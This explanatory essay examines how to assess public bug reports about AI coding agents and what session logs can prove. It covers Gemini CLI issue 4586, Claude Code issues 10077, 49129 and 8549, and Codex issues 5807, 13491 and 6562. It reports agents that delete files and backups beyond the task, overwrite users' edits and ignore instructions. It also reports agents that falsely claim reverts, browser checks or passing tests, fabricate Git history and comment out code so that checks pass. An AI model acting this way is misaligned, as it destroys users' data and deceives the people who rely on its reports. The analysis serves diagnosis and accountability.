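Many reporters have good reasons not to publish a full log. Anthropic warns that if a tool reads a file of passwords or a command prints a password, the harness writes the password into the log unencrypted. The log may also include an employer's source code. Claude Code's `/heapdump` command saves the contents of the program's memory to a file that is even riskier to share, since it contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held. OpenAI tells users to check logs for sensitive information before sharing them.

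Al Hasan and Biswas found that public issues often omit the exact prompts, either for privacy or because the project is private. They therefore didn't try to infer the intent behind the prompts and instead recorded what they could observe in the reports, such as whether the agent had write access, called tools by itself or ran terminal commands.

How much a missing prompt matters depends on the complaint. Even without the prompt, a deletion command and its result can show that the agent deleted a folder, but not that the deletion was unwanted, because the user might have asked for it. To check a complaint about an ignored instruction, a reader needs the prompt as well as the agent's actions. Without the prompt, the reader has only the reporter's paraphrase, and "I told it not to touch the config" could describe a clear prohibition or a vague remark made forty messages earlier.

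By default, Codex redacts the text of each prompt from its monitoring events and records only the prompt's length. The events still include the decision on each tool call, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and a snippet of its output. A reader could use them to establish that a command ran and that a rule had approved it, but without the prompt text could not tell whether the command was part of the task.

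Other kinds of redaction weaken the evidence less. Replacing a password with a marker such as `[PASSWORD]` hardly matters, unless the complaint is that the agent exposed the password. Removing the contents of source files prevents readers from judging whether the agent's code was correct, but it leaves the order of the calls, the exit codes and the file names. In the invented log above, a reader could still see that the agent never ran all the tests after its last edit.

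File names and paths need more care because they connect the parts of a report. If a reporter replaces every path with `[PATH]` in the prompt, the command and the error message, nobody can tell whether the agent deleted the folder that the user named or a different one. Numbered markers such as `[FOLDER-1]` and `[FOLDER-2]` keep the names private but still distinguish the folders. It also helps to state which folders were inside the project, since some permission modes allow deletions there without asking.

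Reporters should mark each cut so that readers don't mistake it for a gap in the session. They should also copy the original log to another folder, because Claude Code and Gemini CLI may delete it after 30 days, and a maintainer may not ask about the removed part until after that.

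## What do reports of deleted files document?

Deleted files are among the most alarming subjects in the trackers. Someone who reports a deletion usually claims both that the data is gone and that the agent destroyed it in a particular way. The loss ought to be easy to check, but the explanation needs separate evidence because reporters often get it from the agent itself.

A mistake by the model, the harness or the user can leave the same empty folder, so the loss alone doesn't show which of them was at fault.

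### Files that seemed to vanish: Gemini CLI issue 4586

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who said he was not a developer, tried out Gemini CLI on Windows. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project". The session ended with the folder empty and a message from Gemini that it had lost his data. Gupta filed issue 4586 and wrote a blog post about the session. In a long discussion of the post on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News, readers quote the commands from the transcript and test them.

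Their quotations give roughly this sequence:

1. Gemini reported that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and tried another approach.
2. It requested `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which should create a folder next to the working folder. The two dots stand for the parent folder.
3. It requested `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk matches every file but not the subfolders.
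4. It found the subfolders still in place and tried to move them individually.
5. It looked for the moved files, could not find them and apologized.

According to Gupta's post, which he said he had written with the help of AI, the files were lost because `mkdir` failed without anyone noticing and each file that Gemini moved then overwrote the one before it.

On Windows, an agent can lose files by moving them one at a time to a folder that doesn't exist. Suppose it tries to move `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt` to a missing folder, `..\new`. The command `move a.txt ..\new` moves the file to the parent folder and renames it `new`. When the agent moves `b.txt`, it replaces that file, and `c.txt` then replaces `b.txt`. One file remains, named `new`, with the contents of `c.txt`.

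The Linux command `mv` also renames a single file when the destination folder is missing. One Hacker News reader showed that it returns exit code 0, so a log would record each of the three moves as a success. An agent can avoid the problem by ending the destination with a slash or backslash, which marks it as a folder. When another reader tried this on Windows with a missing folder, the command failed without moving anything.

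However, Gemini used an asterisk, which changes the result. Two readers, layer8 and Ukv, said that when several files match and the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows returns the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". A third reader, llm_nerd, said that Windows creates the missing folder instead. These accounts conflict, but neither behavior would produce a chain of overwrites. `move` also normally prompts for confirmation before replacing a file, but this is weaker evidence because layer8 added that it doesn't prompt when run from a batch file, which Gemini CLI might have used.

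The state of the folders afterwards is better evidence, because each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | What should follow | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` failed, and each file overwrote the last | One file named "anuraag_xyz project" remains in the parent folder | A reader, clippyplz, found no such file in the output |
| `mkdir` failed, and Windows refused to move the files | The files stay in the original folder | The files left the folder |
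| `mkdir` created the folder in an unexpected place | The files arrive there intact | Gupta reportedly found them in the root of the `C:` drive |

The last entry comes from Gupta's follow-up in the issue, which suttontom quoted and linked in the Hacker News discussion: "Okay, my bad. I did find these files in the C:\ root". Gupta added that Gemini's replies, and later analyses by Gemini and Claude, had misled him. He still considered the bug valid, though much less severe. The quotation is second-hand, but it is consistent with the readers' tests. Before it appeared, another reader had argued that the files must still be somewhere, because `move` does not normally delete anything.

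Gemini's apology was closer to the truth than the blog post in stating that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location", which seems to be what happened. But it also stated that the data was lost and the failure irreversible, and it had no evidence for that. Gemini had searched only the project folder, and said that the restrictions of its environment prevented it from looking elsewhere.

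### How the files may have reached the root of the drive

The follow-up, as suttontom quoted it, doesn't explain how the files got to the root of the drive. One possibility is that the harness altered the path. According to Google's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, Gemini CLI ran commands on Windows through `cmd.exe /c`, which starts the older Windows command interpreter. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a program that executes JavaScript outside a browser. According to *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"* (Copilot, 2026), a change to an unrelated project, Node.js puts a backslash before each inner quotation mark, but `cmd.exe` doesn't recognize that convention and garbles the path.

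If the same thing happened in Gupta's session, `mkdir` would have received the destination `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` as `\..\anuraag_xyz project\`. On Windows, a path that starts with a backslash begins at the root of the current drive, where the two dots have no effect because the root has no parent. `mkdir` would then have created `C:\anuraag_xyz project` without an error, and `move` would have put the files inside it. Gemini would have looked for them next to the working folder and found nothing.

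This reconstruction would explain why no error message appeared and why Gupta found the files where he did, but it is only a hypothesis. Gemini CLI's code is public, so anyone can check the hypothesis by reading how the July 2025 release built its commands or by running that release on Windows.

Users of the code editor Cursor have reported a more destructive fault of this kind. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, the agent tried to delete one temporary folder with `rmdir /s /q`, which deletes a folder and its contents without asking. The recorded command has backslashes before its inner quotation marks. The reporter says the deletion spread across the drive, and blames both the quoting and the command's running from inside the folder it was deleting. According to a reply in another thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, the scenario is familiar, and certain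 quoting between PowerShell and `cmd.exe` can reduce a path to the root of the drive. In such a case, the model may have named the right folder, and the fault lies in how the software passed on the name.

In issue 4586, the model's clearest fault was falsely stating that the data was gone. The harness probably contributed, because it let a shell command move files out of the project but, by Gemini's account, did not let the agent look for them there afterwards. If the quoting hypothesis is right, the harness also sent the files to the wrong place. Gupta's settings contributed little. Some readers faulted him for working without Gemini CLI's optional sandbox, and one argued that he should not have asked for changes outside the project folder, but neither choice explains why the files ended up in `C:\`.

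The version in which the files were permanently lost had already spread widely. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary in its AI incident monitor, refers to irreversible data loss. AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reproduces a news article that describes the chain of overwrites as fact. The technology news site Slashdot repeated the claim that only the last file had survived. It added that Google had not answered a request for comment from the news site Mashable before Mashable published its report.

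### Home directory or root: Claude Code issue 10077

In October 2025 a user reported in issue 10077 that Claude Code had deleted the contents of their home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files, on a computer running Ubuntu Linux. The loss is less in doubt than the command that caused it. According to some accounts, the deletion started at the root directory, `/`, which contains everything on the system. According to others, the command contained a tilde, `~`, which the shell expanded into the path of the home directory.

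A shell rewrites parts of a command before running it. If a word begins with an unquoted `~`, the shell normally replaces the tilde with the user's home directory, so if a user called Ana enters `rm -rf ~/` on Linux, the shell runs `rm -rf /home/ana/`. The `-r` option makes `rm` delete folders and everything in them, and `-f` stops it from asking for confirmation.

It is easy to delete the home directory by mistake when trying to remove a folder named `~`. If a program saves a file to `~/notes.txt` without going through a shell, nothing expands the tilde, so the program may create a folder with that name inside the project. An agent or a person may later try to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~` and delete the home directory instead. The safe command is `rm -r ./~`, because the shell doesn't expand the tilde when it follows `./`. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* mentions a Claude Code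 report, issue 12637, that involved a folder literally named `~`.

Docker also attributes issue 10077 to shell expansion. So does *Claude Code's File-Deletion Track Record Spurs Community Safety Guide*, a gentic.news article marked as AI-generated, which dates the issue to October 21, 2025. Yurukusa's *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory* gives the command as `rm -rf ~/`. Another page by Yurukusa says more generally that Claude Code has run `rm -rf /`.

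Three accounts that blame a tilde are less convincing than they seem. The article on gentic.news credits a guide on dev.to, where Yurukusa also publishes, so the article and Yurukusa's account may share a source. Yurukusa adds that the user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository. The same detail appears in a separate report, posted on Reddit in December 2025, of a command that deleted the home directory on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes that command as ending in `~/`. Yurukusa may have combined the two incidents. Docker describes them separately. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for isolating programs, though that doesn't make its description wrong.

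Reporters also confuse the root directory with the home directory. In *Cursor tried to wipe my computer*, a user of Cursor 1.1.3 on a Mac wrote that the agent had added "the root directory" to a deletion command, but the second target in the pasted command, `rm -rf /crushwork ~/`, is the home directory. When a report doesn't include the command, "root" may mean either directory.

The recorded tool call would be the best evidence for issue 10077, because it contains the text the model wrote before the shell changed it. The output alone could still help show where the deletion began. If an ordinary user runs a deletion from the root directory, `rm` usually prints many "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/etc`. A deletion that starts in the home directory produces few or none, since the user owns most of the files there. But the output would not show how the wrong target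 got into the command.

A literal `rm -rf /` is an unlikely explanation for a deletion that begins at the root, because the GNU version of `rm`, which most releases of Ubuntu use, rejects that command unless the user adds a special option. It does run `rm -rf /*`, because the shell replaces `/*` with a list of the folders in the root directory. An agent can produce this command by accident. If a script contains `rm -rf "$BUILD"/*` and nothing has set the variable `BUILD`, the shell replaces the variable with nothing, which leaves `/*`.

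The secondary accounts alone are not enough to establish where this deletion started. The most common explanation, a tilde, is plausible, but the recorded command is needed to confirm it.

The permission mode is also only partly known. Docker reports that the issue is labeled "bug" and "area:security", and that the user had not started Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, the option for bypass permissions mode. But the user may have had a rule that allowed `rm` commands, or may have approved a permission prompt without noticing the tilde.

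Commands like these are especially hard for the harness to judge because it checks them before the shell expands them. A check that only searches for the path of the home directory won't find it in `rm -rf ~/`. To judge the command correctly, the harness has to predict how the shell will expand it, including variables whose values it may not have. If the model wrote `~/` as a target, the model made the first mistake and the shell worked as designed. Whether the harness should have stopped the command depends on the user's permission rules and the harness version.

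### Steps in the wrong order: Claude Code issue 49129

In April 2026, a user reported in issue 49129 that Claude Code had permanently deleted about 1,500 files (50 GB). *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters* (yurukusa) states that the agent moved the files into a subfolder and then deleted the parent folder. *How to Stop Claude Code from Deleting Your Files* (yurukusa, 2026) gives the same amounts but states only that Claude ran `rm -rf`. Both pages are useful for finding the issue, but they are weak evidence of the cause because they promote a safety add-on that blocks such commands.

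The sequence is easy to reproduce with an invented example. A user asks an agent to sort a folder of photos and get rid of the old one. The agent runs three commands:

1. `mkdir photos/sorted`
2. `mv photos/*.jpg photos/sorted/`
3. `rm -rf photos`

All three commands succeed. After the second, the photos are in `photos/sorted`, and the agent treats `photos` as an old folder that it has emptied. But `sorted` is inside `photos`, so the third command deletes it too. The photos would have survived if the agent had created `sorted` next to `photos`.

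Here the folder exists, the move works, and every result in the log is accurate. The agent has enough information to predict that the last command will destroy the previous command's result. In issue 4586, by contrast, the theory is that the agent overwrote files because it treated a nonexistent folder as real.

Running `rmdir photos` would also have prevented the loss. On Linux and macOS, `rmdir` deletes a folder only if it is empty, so the command would have failed with an error. An agent that believes it has emptied a folder can use `rmdir` to check, whereas `rm -rf` would delete any files still there.

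If the log for issue 49129 contains these commands in this order, it is evidence that the model was at fault, because the harness would have run what the model requested. The user's settings might explain why nobody stopped the last command. But a permission prompt may not have helped much, because a user who had just asked the agent to get rid of the old folder and saw only `rm -rf photos` would have had little reason to refuse.

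The add-on's list also cites issue 36339, which reportedly involves an NTFS junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder's contents appear inside another. A recursive deletion that follows the junction deletes the original files, even though the folder named in the command looks small and harmless. According to the list, this emptied a user's entire profile directory. If so, the model was wrong about the file system, and the deletion command made the mistake worse by following the link. A log showing only the command would make the deletion look much narrower than it was, so a reader would also need a listing that identifies the junction.

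### Cleanup beyond the task: Gemini CLI issue 19729

The most fully documented of these cases is Gemini CLI issue 19729, from February 2026. In *agent deletes user's .git*, kingarrrt describes how the agent deleted a repository's history while repairing the repository. The user pasted the output of `/about`, a command that prints details of the installation. It shows that Gemini CLI version 0.23.0 was running on Linux without a sandbox, with the model set to `auto-gemini-2.5`.

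The project contained a Git submodule, a repository nested inside another. Git usually keeps a repository's history in a folder named `.git`, but in a submodule, `.git` is normally a small file that points to history stored in the outer repository. This submodule had a full `.git` folder instead, and Git was not working properly.

According to the report, the agent did not identify the cause by itself but worked out a plan after some prompting. It renamed `.git` to `.git.bak`, set up the submodule again, and then ran `rm -rf` on `.git.bak` to clean up, which deleted the submodule's local commit history. The user recovered the history from a snapshot, an earlier state of the disk preserved by the ZFS file system.

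The agent made the backup by renaming the folder instead of copying it, so the "backup" was the original, and the only one on the disk apart from the snapshot. Deleting a copy would have done no harm, because the original would still have been in place. The name `.git.bak` suggests a spare copy that can be thrown away once the repair has worked, and if the agent relied on the name, it was wrong about what the folder contained.

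The user had asked for a repair, which did not require tidying the folder. In issue 49129, by contrast, the loss came from doing steps in the wrong order, according to yurukusa. Here the order was reasonable and the repair was apparently complete. The agent could have stopped one command earlier and told the user that `.git.bak` was still there, with no downside.

The report also contains a "root cause analysis" that gives the agent's "internal cleanup logic" as the cause of the deletion, but this part may be unreliable. The agent may well have written the description, which refers to the reporter as "a user" and uses the formal language typical of a model's write-up, whereas the answer about expected behavior is just ".git directory not to be blatted". Nothing in the issue shows that Gemini CLI has a separate cleanup routine, and the model could have requested the deletion like any other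 command. The source code for version 0.23.0 would show whether such a routine exists.

The report does not include a session log or the user's prompts. Its account is specific and coherent, and the user had little to gain from a false report, since the snapshot had already restored the data. Still, an outsider cannot check whether the plan the user discussed with the agent included deleting the backup.

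The report also omits the approval setting. According to the report, the agent ran the command "without seeking explicit user confirmation", but Gemini CLI normally asks before it runs a shell command that could change files. The user may have turned off these prompts, approved `rm` for the rest of the session, or approved this command without realizing what it would delete. The harness may also have failed to ask. The output of `/about` does not show which of these happened. A sandbox limited to the project would not have prevented the deletion, because `.git.bak` was inside the project.

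On this evidence, the decision to delete the backup most likely came from the model. The user's settings may have removed a chance to prevent it, and there is no specific evidence that the harness was at fault. Google's maintainers have not given their own assessment. They have not replied to the issue or assigned it to anyone, and it is still labeled as needing triage.

The user asked Google to require confirmation before the agent deletes anything that it did not create as a temporary file during the session. The proposal is sensible, but a harness that implemented it by keeping a list of new paths could still allow the deletion of `.git.bak`, which the agent created during the session by renaming `.git`. To protect the user's history, the harness would have to record the rename.

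An agent can also delete too much when it cleans up code. In the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post, a user named gpm quoted a session in which Claude set out to remove an unused function but deleted the whole file, `src/main.rs`. Claude noticed the mistake and restored the file with the undo command of the version-control tool Jujutsu. According to gpm, this was the wrong command, and it worked only because gpm had instructed the agent to commit after every terminal command. The comment doesn't include a version number or a full log. As in issue 19729, the user got the data back because an earlier state had been saved.

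## What do reports of ignored instructions document?

To show that an agent ignored an instruction, a report needs evidence of the instruction as well as the action. A complete case has four parts:

1. the exact wording of the instruction;
2. evidence that the harness sent it to the model;
3. evidence that the model still had it in its context when it acted;
4. a file change or command that breaks it.

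Reporters often leave out the wording of their instructions. In the forum post *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user describes giving Codex a tedious job in a large old project and being careful with the prompt "because I did not want internals touched or redesigned". This explains the user's intent without giving the prompt's wording, and readers can't compare it with a list of changed files without knowing what the user counted as "internals".

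Users often have to discover the violation themselves. Chen and colleagues found 60 issues in the Codex and Gemini CLI trackers in which the model had not followed its instructions, and 50 of them were silent errors.

An apology from the agent adds little evidence that it ignored an instruction. When a user writes "I told you not to edit the tests", the complaint puts the rule into the model's context. The model can then agree that it broke the rule, even if the rule wasn't in its context when it made the edit.

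### Instruction files

Users can type instructions into the conversation or keep them in an instruction file, which the harness adds to the prompt so that users don't have to repeat them. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, Codex reads `AGENTS.md` and Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md`. A typical line might be "never edit files in `vendor/`".

The harness enforces deny rules in the permission settings, but it just passes the text of `CLAUDE.md` to the model, so a ban there works only when the model follows it.

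The harness may also never load the instruction file. According to *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, a set of personal notes, Codex looks in a global folder, `~/.codex/`, and then in each folder from the top of the repository down to the user's working folder. If a project keeps an `AGENTS.md` in its `frontend` folder and the user starts Codex at the top of the repository, Codex would not find that file at startup. The notes also mention a size cap, so a rule near the end of a long file might not reach the model. When several files apply, those in deeper folders override the others.

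A rule that the user adds to `CLAUDE.md` during a session may not reach the model right away. Anthropic lists editing the file mid-session among the actions that keep the cache, a stored copy of the prompt that the servers have already processed. This suggests that the harness doesn't immediately replace the version the model already has.

### Never loaded, lost, or not followed

A user who sees an agent break a rule usually can't tell whether the harness never loaded the rule, compaction removed it, or the model had it and didn't follow it. The session log can help distinguish these explanations.

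| Explanation | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|
| Never loaded | The instruction's text doesn't appear anywhere before the violation |
| Lost in compaction | The instruction appears, then a compaction whose summary omits it, then the violation |
| Present but not followed | The instruction appears, and either no compaction follows before the violation or the summary still contains it |

If the instruction came from a file, its absence from the log is weak evidence that the model never received it, because a harness can send text to the model without logging it. A user can test this by opening a new session in the same folder, with the same version, and asking the agent to quote its rule about `vendor/`. If the agent gives the exact wording without first reading the file through a tool call, the harness must have loaded the rule. A rule missing from a compaction summary may also still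 reach the model, because the harness may supply the instruction file again after compaction.

If the user typed the instruction, the log should contain that message. Some companies also have a copy in the monitoring events they collect from Claude Code, which include the prompt text if the company has turned on prompt logging. After an upgrade described in Anthropic's release notes, those events also include the model's responses unless the company turns this off.

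Compaction is too rare to assume it happened in a session without evidence. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington analysis of session records, found at least one compaction in 4.4% of 5,319 Claude sessions and 17.4% of 2,739 Codex sessions. But sessions that lead to complaints are probably longer than average, so compaction could be much more common in them. Users can also miss a compaction, since 67% of Claude's compactions and 82.5% of Codex's in the same data happened automatically while the agent was working.

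Even when compaction occurred, it may not explain the violation. *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025) describes a Claude Code session in which the user was converting a large program to a newer style of code. At the start, the user set out a pattern that included keeping the original function signatures, the names and inputs through which other code calls a function. The harness later compacted the conversation, and by the final batch of files the agent was no longer following the user's instructions.

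The user blames the compaction, but Claude converted code correctly for some time afterwards and added the pattern to `CLAUDE.md`, so it must have kept at least part of the instruction. The summary may have preserved the general pattern and dropped a detail, or the model may have had the whole instruction and stopped following it. The text of the summary would show which.

### An edited configuration file: Claude Code issue 8549

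In September 2025 a user reported in issue 8549 that Claude Code had violated the instruction "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code" while changing a live application. Al Hasan and Biswas quote the report at length. The user was running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on macOS, and the application ran on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's servers.

According to the report, the agent edited `wrangler.toml`, the application's configuration file, and the system then failed to start. The agent later claimed that it had reverted the edit and that `git diff` showed no changes, but the edit was still there. It also added a package for Amazon's S3 storage service, and the live application crashed with the error "DOMParser is not defined". The user had to roll back to an earlier version.

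An outsider can check some of this. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, one day before the date in the report, so the model name is possible. The error message is also plausible. Browsers provide `DOMParser` for reading XML, and JavaScript code that relies on it fails with this message in environments that lack it. Anyone could deploy a small test application with the same package to see whether it crashes, though the result may depend on the package's version.

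The only evidence for the edit to `wrangler.toml` is the reporter's account. The issue names the file and quotes the instruction, which is more detail than many reports give, but proving the edit would take a diff of the file and the tool call that changed it. Al Hasan and Biswas include the case among their confirmed failures, but they worked from the issue reports, so their classification is not independent evidence that the edit happened.

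The user apparently gave the instruction in the conversation, so a failure to load a file probably doesn't explain the edit. The quoted passages don't show whether the conversation was compacted between the instruction and the edit. They use "User" for the reporter and "Claude" for the agent, so an agent may have drafted the report. If so, even the quoted instruction should be checked against the original message.

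The reporter also complains that the agent falsely claimed to have reverted the change, which is a separate problem from the broken instruction. Part of the agent's statement may have been accurate. `git diff` normally leaves out committed changes, and the reporter writes that the agent had pushed code, which sends commits to a server. If those commits included the edit to `wrangler.toml`, the command would have printed nothing for that file. The agent would then have reported the output correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The log would show whether and when the agent ran the command.

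### The user's own edits: Codex issue 5807

Chen and colleagues included a Codex issue in their study only if it had a linked pull request or comments from at least three people besides the reporter. Issues 5807, 13491 and 5957 all met this condition, though a comment doesn't necessarily confirm a fault.

Chen and colleagues don't quote any instruction that Codex broke in issue 5807, where it overwrote the user's changes to a file without asking. The user may have assumed that no agent would need to be told to ask first. Codex's built-in instructions, which outsiders can look up, may also have contained a relevant rule.

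The missing request for permission may reflect the user's settings. OpenAI's Codex has an "Auto" setting that lets it edit files in the working directory without approval.

An agent can overwrite a user's work by accident if both edit the same file:

1. The agent reads `settings.py`.
2. The user changes line 10 and saves the file.
3. The agent writes the whole file again from the copy it read earlier, and the user's change disappears.

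To address this sequence, the reporter proposes that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying the model's patch. If the file has changed, the harness could refuse the edit and make the agent read the file again.

An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and added, "This needs to be addressed at the model level." The reply is good evidence that OpenAI recognized the problem. It doesn't confirm what happened in this user's session, and the comment about the model level is the developer's judgment about the cause. OpenAI says elsewhere that issues and pull requests record many of its design decisions, so an outsider could look for the attempted fix. Not finding it would be only weak evidence against the developer's account, since the team may have tested the fix privately.

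A version check would not help if the model read the new version of `settings.py`, treated the user's change to line 10 as a mistake, and reversed it, because the check would still pass. The developer may have meant this case.

Another user described something similar in October 2025, in the forum post *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*. The user wrote that whenever they changed, added or moved files while Codex was working, Codex restored the files to the previous commit as "clean up". The post supports the claim that Codex sometimes undid users' work, but the mechanism may differ from the one in issue 5807. Restoring a file to its last commit usually takes a Git command, which a check that runs only before patches would miss. An outdated patch and a call to `git restore` would be easy to distinguish in a log.

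A reply to the post advised the user to let Codex work in its own branch, a separate line of changes. A separate branch protects the user's files only if Codex also has its own copy of the project folder, because people and programs working in the same folder share any uncommitted edits.

### A helper that acted as the coordinator: Codex issue 13491

Issue 13491 concerns the Codex helper that acted as a second coordinator. According to Chen and colleagues, the coordinating agent had started it with the option `fork_context=true`. The harness therefore gave the helper a copy of the coordinator's conversation, followed by a handoff message with the instruction to do its own task.

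The evidence for the instruction is unusually good in this case because the harness supplied the instruction. An outsider can find the handoff message in Codex's source code for that release instead of relying on the reporter's memory. The harness also adds the message just before the helper begins, so compaction is unlikely to have removed it. The helper's log should contain the message, the task and any calls to start more agents.

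A reader without the log has to take the reporter's word for what task the coordinator assigned and how many agents the helper tried to start. The task matters because the coordinator might have told the helper to divide the work further.

Other users have described the same kind of confusion. The changelog of Trellis, a third-party tool used with Codex, describes a helper that inherited the coordinator's conversation, including its earlier calls to start agents. The helper then followed the coordinator's rule about waiting for helpers as if it were the coordinator, and one recorded call set a waiting time of eight minutes. Trellis's developers then instructed the coordinator to start helpers without the earlier conversation. In the forum post *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user described making that the default too, and adding a rule against helpers starting further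 helpers unless the user explicitly requests it.

These accounts don't prove the details of issue 13491, but they make its explanation more credible. They also show the limits of a common safeguard, a cap on how deeply agents can nest. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex has such a cap by default, which stops a helper from starting an endless chain of agents. Anthropic fixed the cap in Claude Code so that it also counts helpers that inherit a conversation. But a cap doesn't help when a helper waits for agents it never started. It also may not get the original task done, since a helper that can't start more agents could still act as if it were the coordinator.

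### Forgotten edits: Codex issue 5957

In the session reported in issue 5957, compaction dropped Codex's record of its own edits. The user had expected Codex to keep editing a Java project until the task was complete.

The best evidence for this kind of report is the summary together with the state of the project. If `git diff` lists edits from before the compaction and the summary doesn't mention them, a reader can confirm the omission without relying on the reporter's account. The log should also show that the agent made the edits.

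This case shows how compaction can remove information that an agent needs, but it isn't clearly a case of an ignored instruction. Chen and colleagues list its cause as context overflow, meaning the conversation had grown too long. The agent may still have had the user's request and lacked only the record of its progress. The harness also isn't always entirely at fault when compaction loses information, since a model often writes the summary and may have left the information out.

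On OpenAI's forum, users who had the same problem recommend making the agent inspect the project. In *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*, one user suggests telling the agent to review changed files, diffs and unresolved issues and reconstruct the state of the task before continuing. The user advises against beginning the instruction with "after compaction", because the agent may not detect that compaction has occurred. An agent could therefore have an "after compaction" instruction in its context and fail to follow it because it hadn't detected the compaction.

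### Ambiguous and conflicting instructions

An agent reported for ignoring an instruction has sometimes read it differently from the user or given priority to another one. For example, Trellis's developers traced one problem to a rule that began "ALWAYS wait for every spawned subagent", which they later called ambiguous. The rule doesn't specify which agent should wait, so a subagent that inherits it can reasonably conclude that the rule applies to it.

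Instructions from the harness can also conflict with the user's, so that the agent appears to refuse a plain request. The blog article *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* (rentierdigital.xyz) discusses Claude Code issues from April 2026 in which helper agents read files and then declined to edit them, citing a system instruction not to augment the code. The article attributes the refusals to three sentences that Anthropic adds to every file the agent reads. It is weak evidence of how common the problem was, but the transcripts it describes would at least show which instruction the agent cited.

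The reply is partly persuasive for issue 8549, because the user allowed new code and the agent may have treated new lines in `wrangler.toml` as an addition. A diff could test this. If it showed only added lines, the literal reading would be defensible. If the agent had changed or removed existing lines, the only defense would be that a configuration file isn't code, which is a poor argument when the user wanted to leave a working system alone. Adding the storage package, by contrast, didn't in itself break the rule, because the instruction permitted additions, though the crash may have been the agent's fault.

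The reply is harder to assess for issue 5807 without the wording of an instruction. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends telling the agent to preserve intended behavior. Even with that instruction, an agent that finds an unexplained edit has to guess whether the user intended it. Asking the user would have been safer, since there may be no other copy of an uncommitted edit.

It has little bearing on issue 5957, where the agent's problem was missing information.

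The reply is most convincing for issue 13491. OpenAI states that Codex starts helpers only when the user explicitly asks for them. If the user had asked, the copied conversation would have contained that request, and the helper would have received both a request to delegate and a message telling it to do its own task. The handoff message came later and was more specific, so the helper should probably have followed it, but the message's formal priority also matters. *Codex CLI Context Management Research* gives the order of priority as system, developer, user and then assistant messages. If the harness sent the handoff with a higher priority than the user's original request, the model made the clearer mistake. If both had the same priority, the harness left the model to resolve a conflict that the harness could have avoided by not copying the request.

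## What do reports of false success document?

In a report of false success, the agent said it had done something, such as running the tests, and the user says it hadn't. These failures are hard to notice because nothing crashes and the agent's final message reports the success the user hoped for. Chen and colleagues found 20 issues in which the model's claims didn't match the facts on the user's device. Eighteen were silent errors, and in the other two the false claim led to a loop of repeated actions.

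Long sessions make false claims even harder to notice, because few users will read every tool call to check one claim. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which runs from the user's message to the agent's final answer.

A report of false success can be among the easiest complaints to check once someone doubts the agent's claim. The model can act on the computer only through tool calls, so if the agent says it ran a command, the session log should contain a matching call. A matching call with a suitable result usually shows that the claim was true. A missing call is evidence of a false claim only if the log is complete and includes the logs of any helper agents.

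This check works for claims about commands, files and websites. It can't test a claim like "I reviewed the function for edge cases" if the function's text was already in the conversation, because that review needed no tool call.

### Deception, fabrication and false assurance

Al Hasan and Biswas use three labels for misleading reports by agents. The examples come from Claude Code's tracker.

| Label | What the agent did | Example | Evidence that would settle it |
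|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Claimed an action or investigation without evidence of having performed it | Issue 8549, the false claim of a reverted edit | The tool call for the claimed action |
| Fabrication | Also produced false evidence, such as an invented terminal log | Issue 7268, an invented Git history | The real output, or the repository itself |
| False assurance | Presented flawed, unsafe or unverified work with great confidence | Issue 16518, "production-ready" code with 16 serious security flaws | A test of the work |

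Suppose an agent has run no tests. Under this scheme, writing "All tests pass" is deception, adding a made-up test report is fabrication, and writing "This is ready for production" is false assurance. One incident can have several labels.

The log is least useful for false assurance. It can show that the agent tested nothing, but someone has to examine the code to find out whether it is flawed. Even a real test result can mislead. In Claude Code issue 5854, the agent was supposed to fix mismatched data types but instead commented out the code that caused the errors. An agent that does this can rerun the check and truthfully report that the errors are gone, and only the diff shows that it disabled the code instead of fixing it.

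Al Hasan and Biswas don't mean these labels to imply intent, but they also write that agents "actively manipulate the environment to feign task completion", and feigning implies intent. An issue report can't establish intent. A model may write "all tests pass" simply because messages at the end of a programming task often contain those words.

Another weakness of the definition of deception is that it depends on missing evidence. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that public issues rarely include internal execution traces. An issue without a log contains no evidence that the agent ran the tests, even if it did. Some of the cases they label as deception may therefore rest on the user's word, and a full log could change the label.

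### Browser checks without a tool call: Codex issue 6562

In issue 6562, Codex claimed to have checked a web application by starting it with `pnpm dev`, opening the browser's developer tools, clearing the network log and observing the contents of a request.

Codex could have run `pnpm dev` as a shell command. If it did, the log should contain a shell call with that command, followed by the application's startup messages. The other three steps require controlling a browser, through either a browser tool or a script run from the shell. The deciding log entry would be a call to one of these, with a result that contains the request. According to Chen and colleagues, the harness had no record of the claimed actions.

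The lack of browser tools makes the case stronger. A reporter can remove a call from a log, but a session without a browser tool has no browser-tool call to remove. The reader would still have to rule out that the agent used a script instead.

Default settings can help in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, Codex runs with network access off by default. If an agent claims to have downloaded a package in such a session, the log should also contain an approval or some other sign that the user allowed it.

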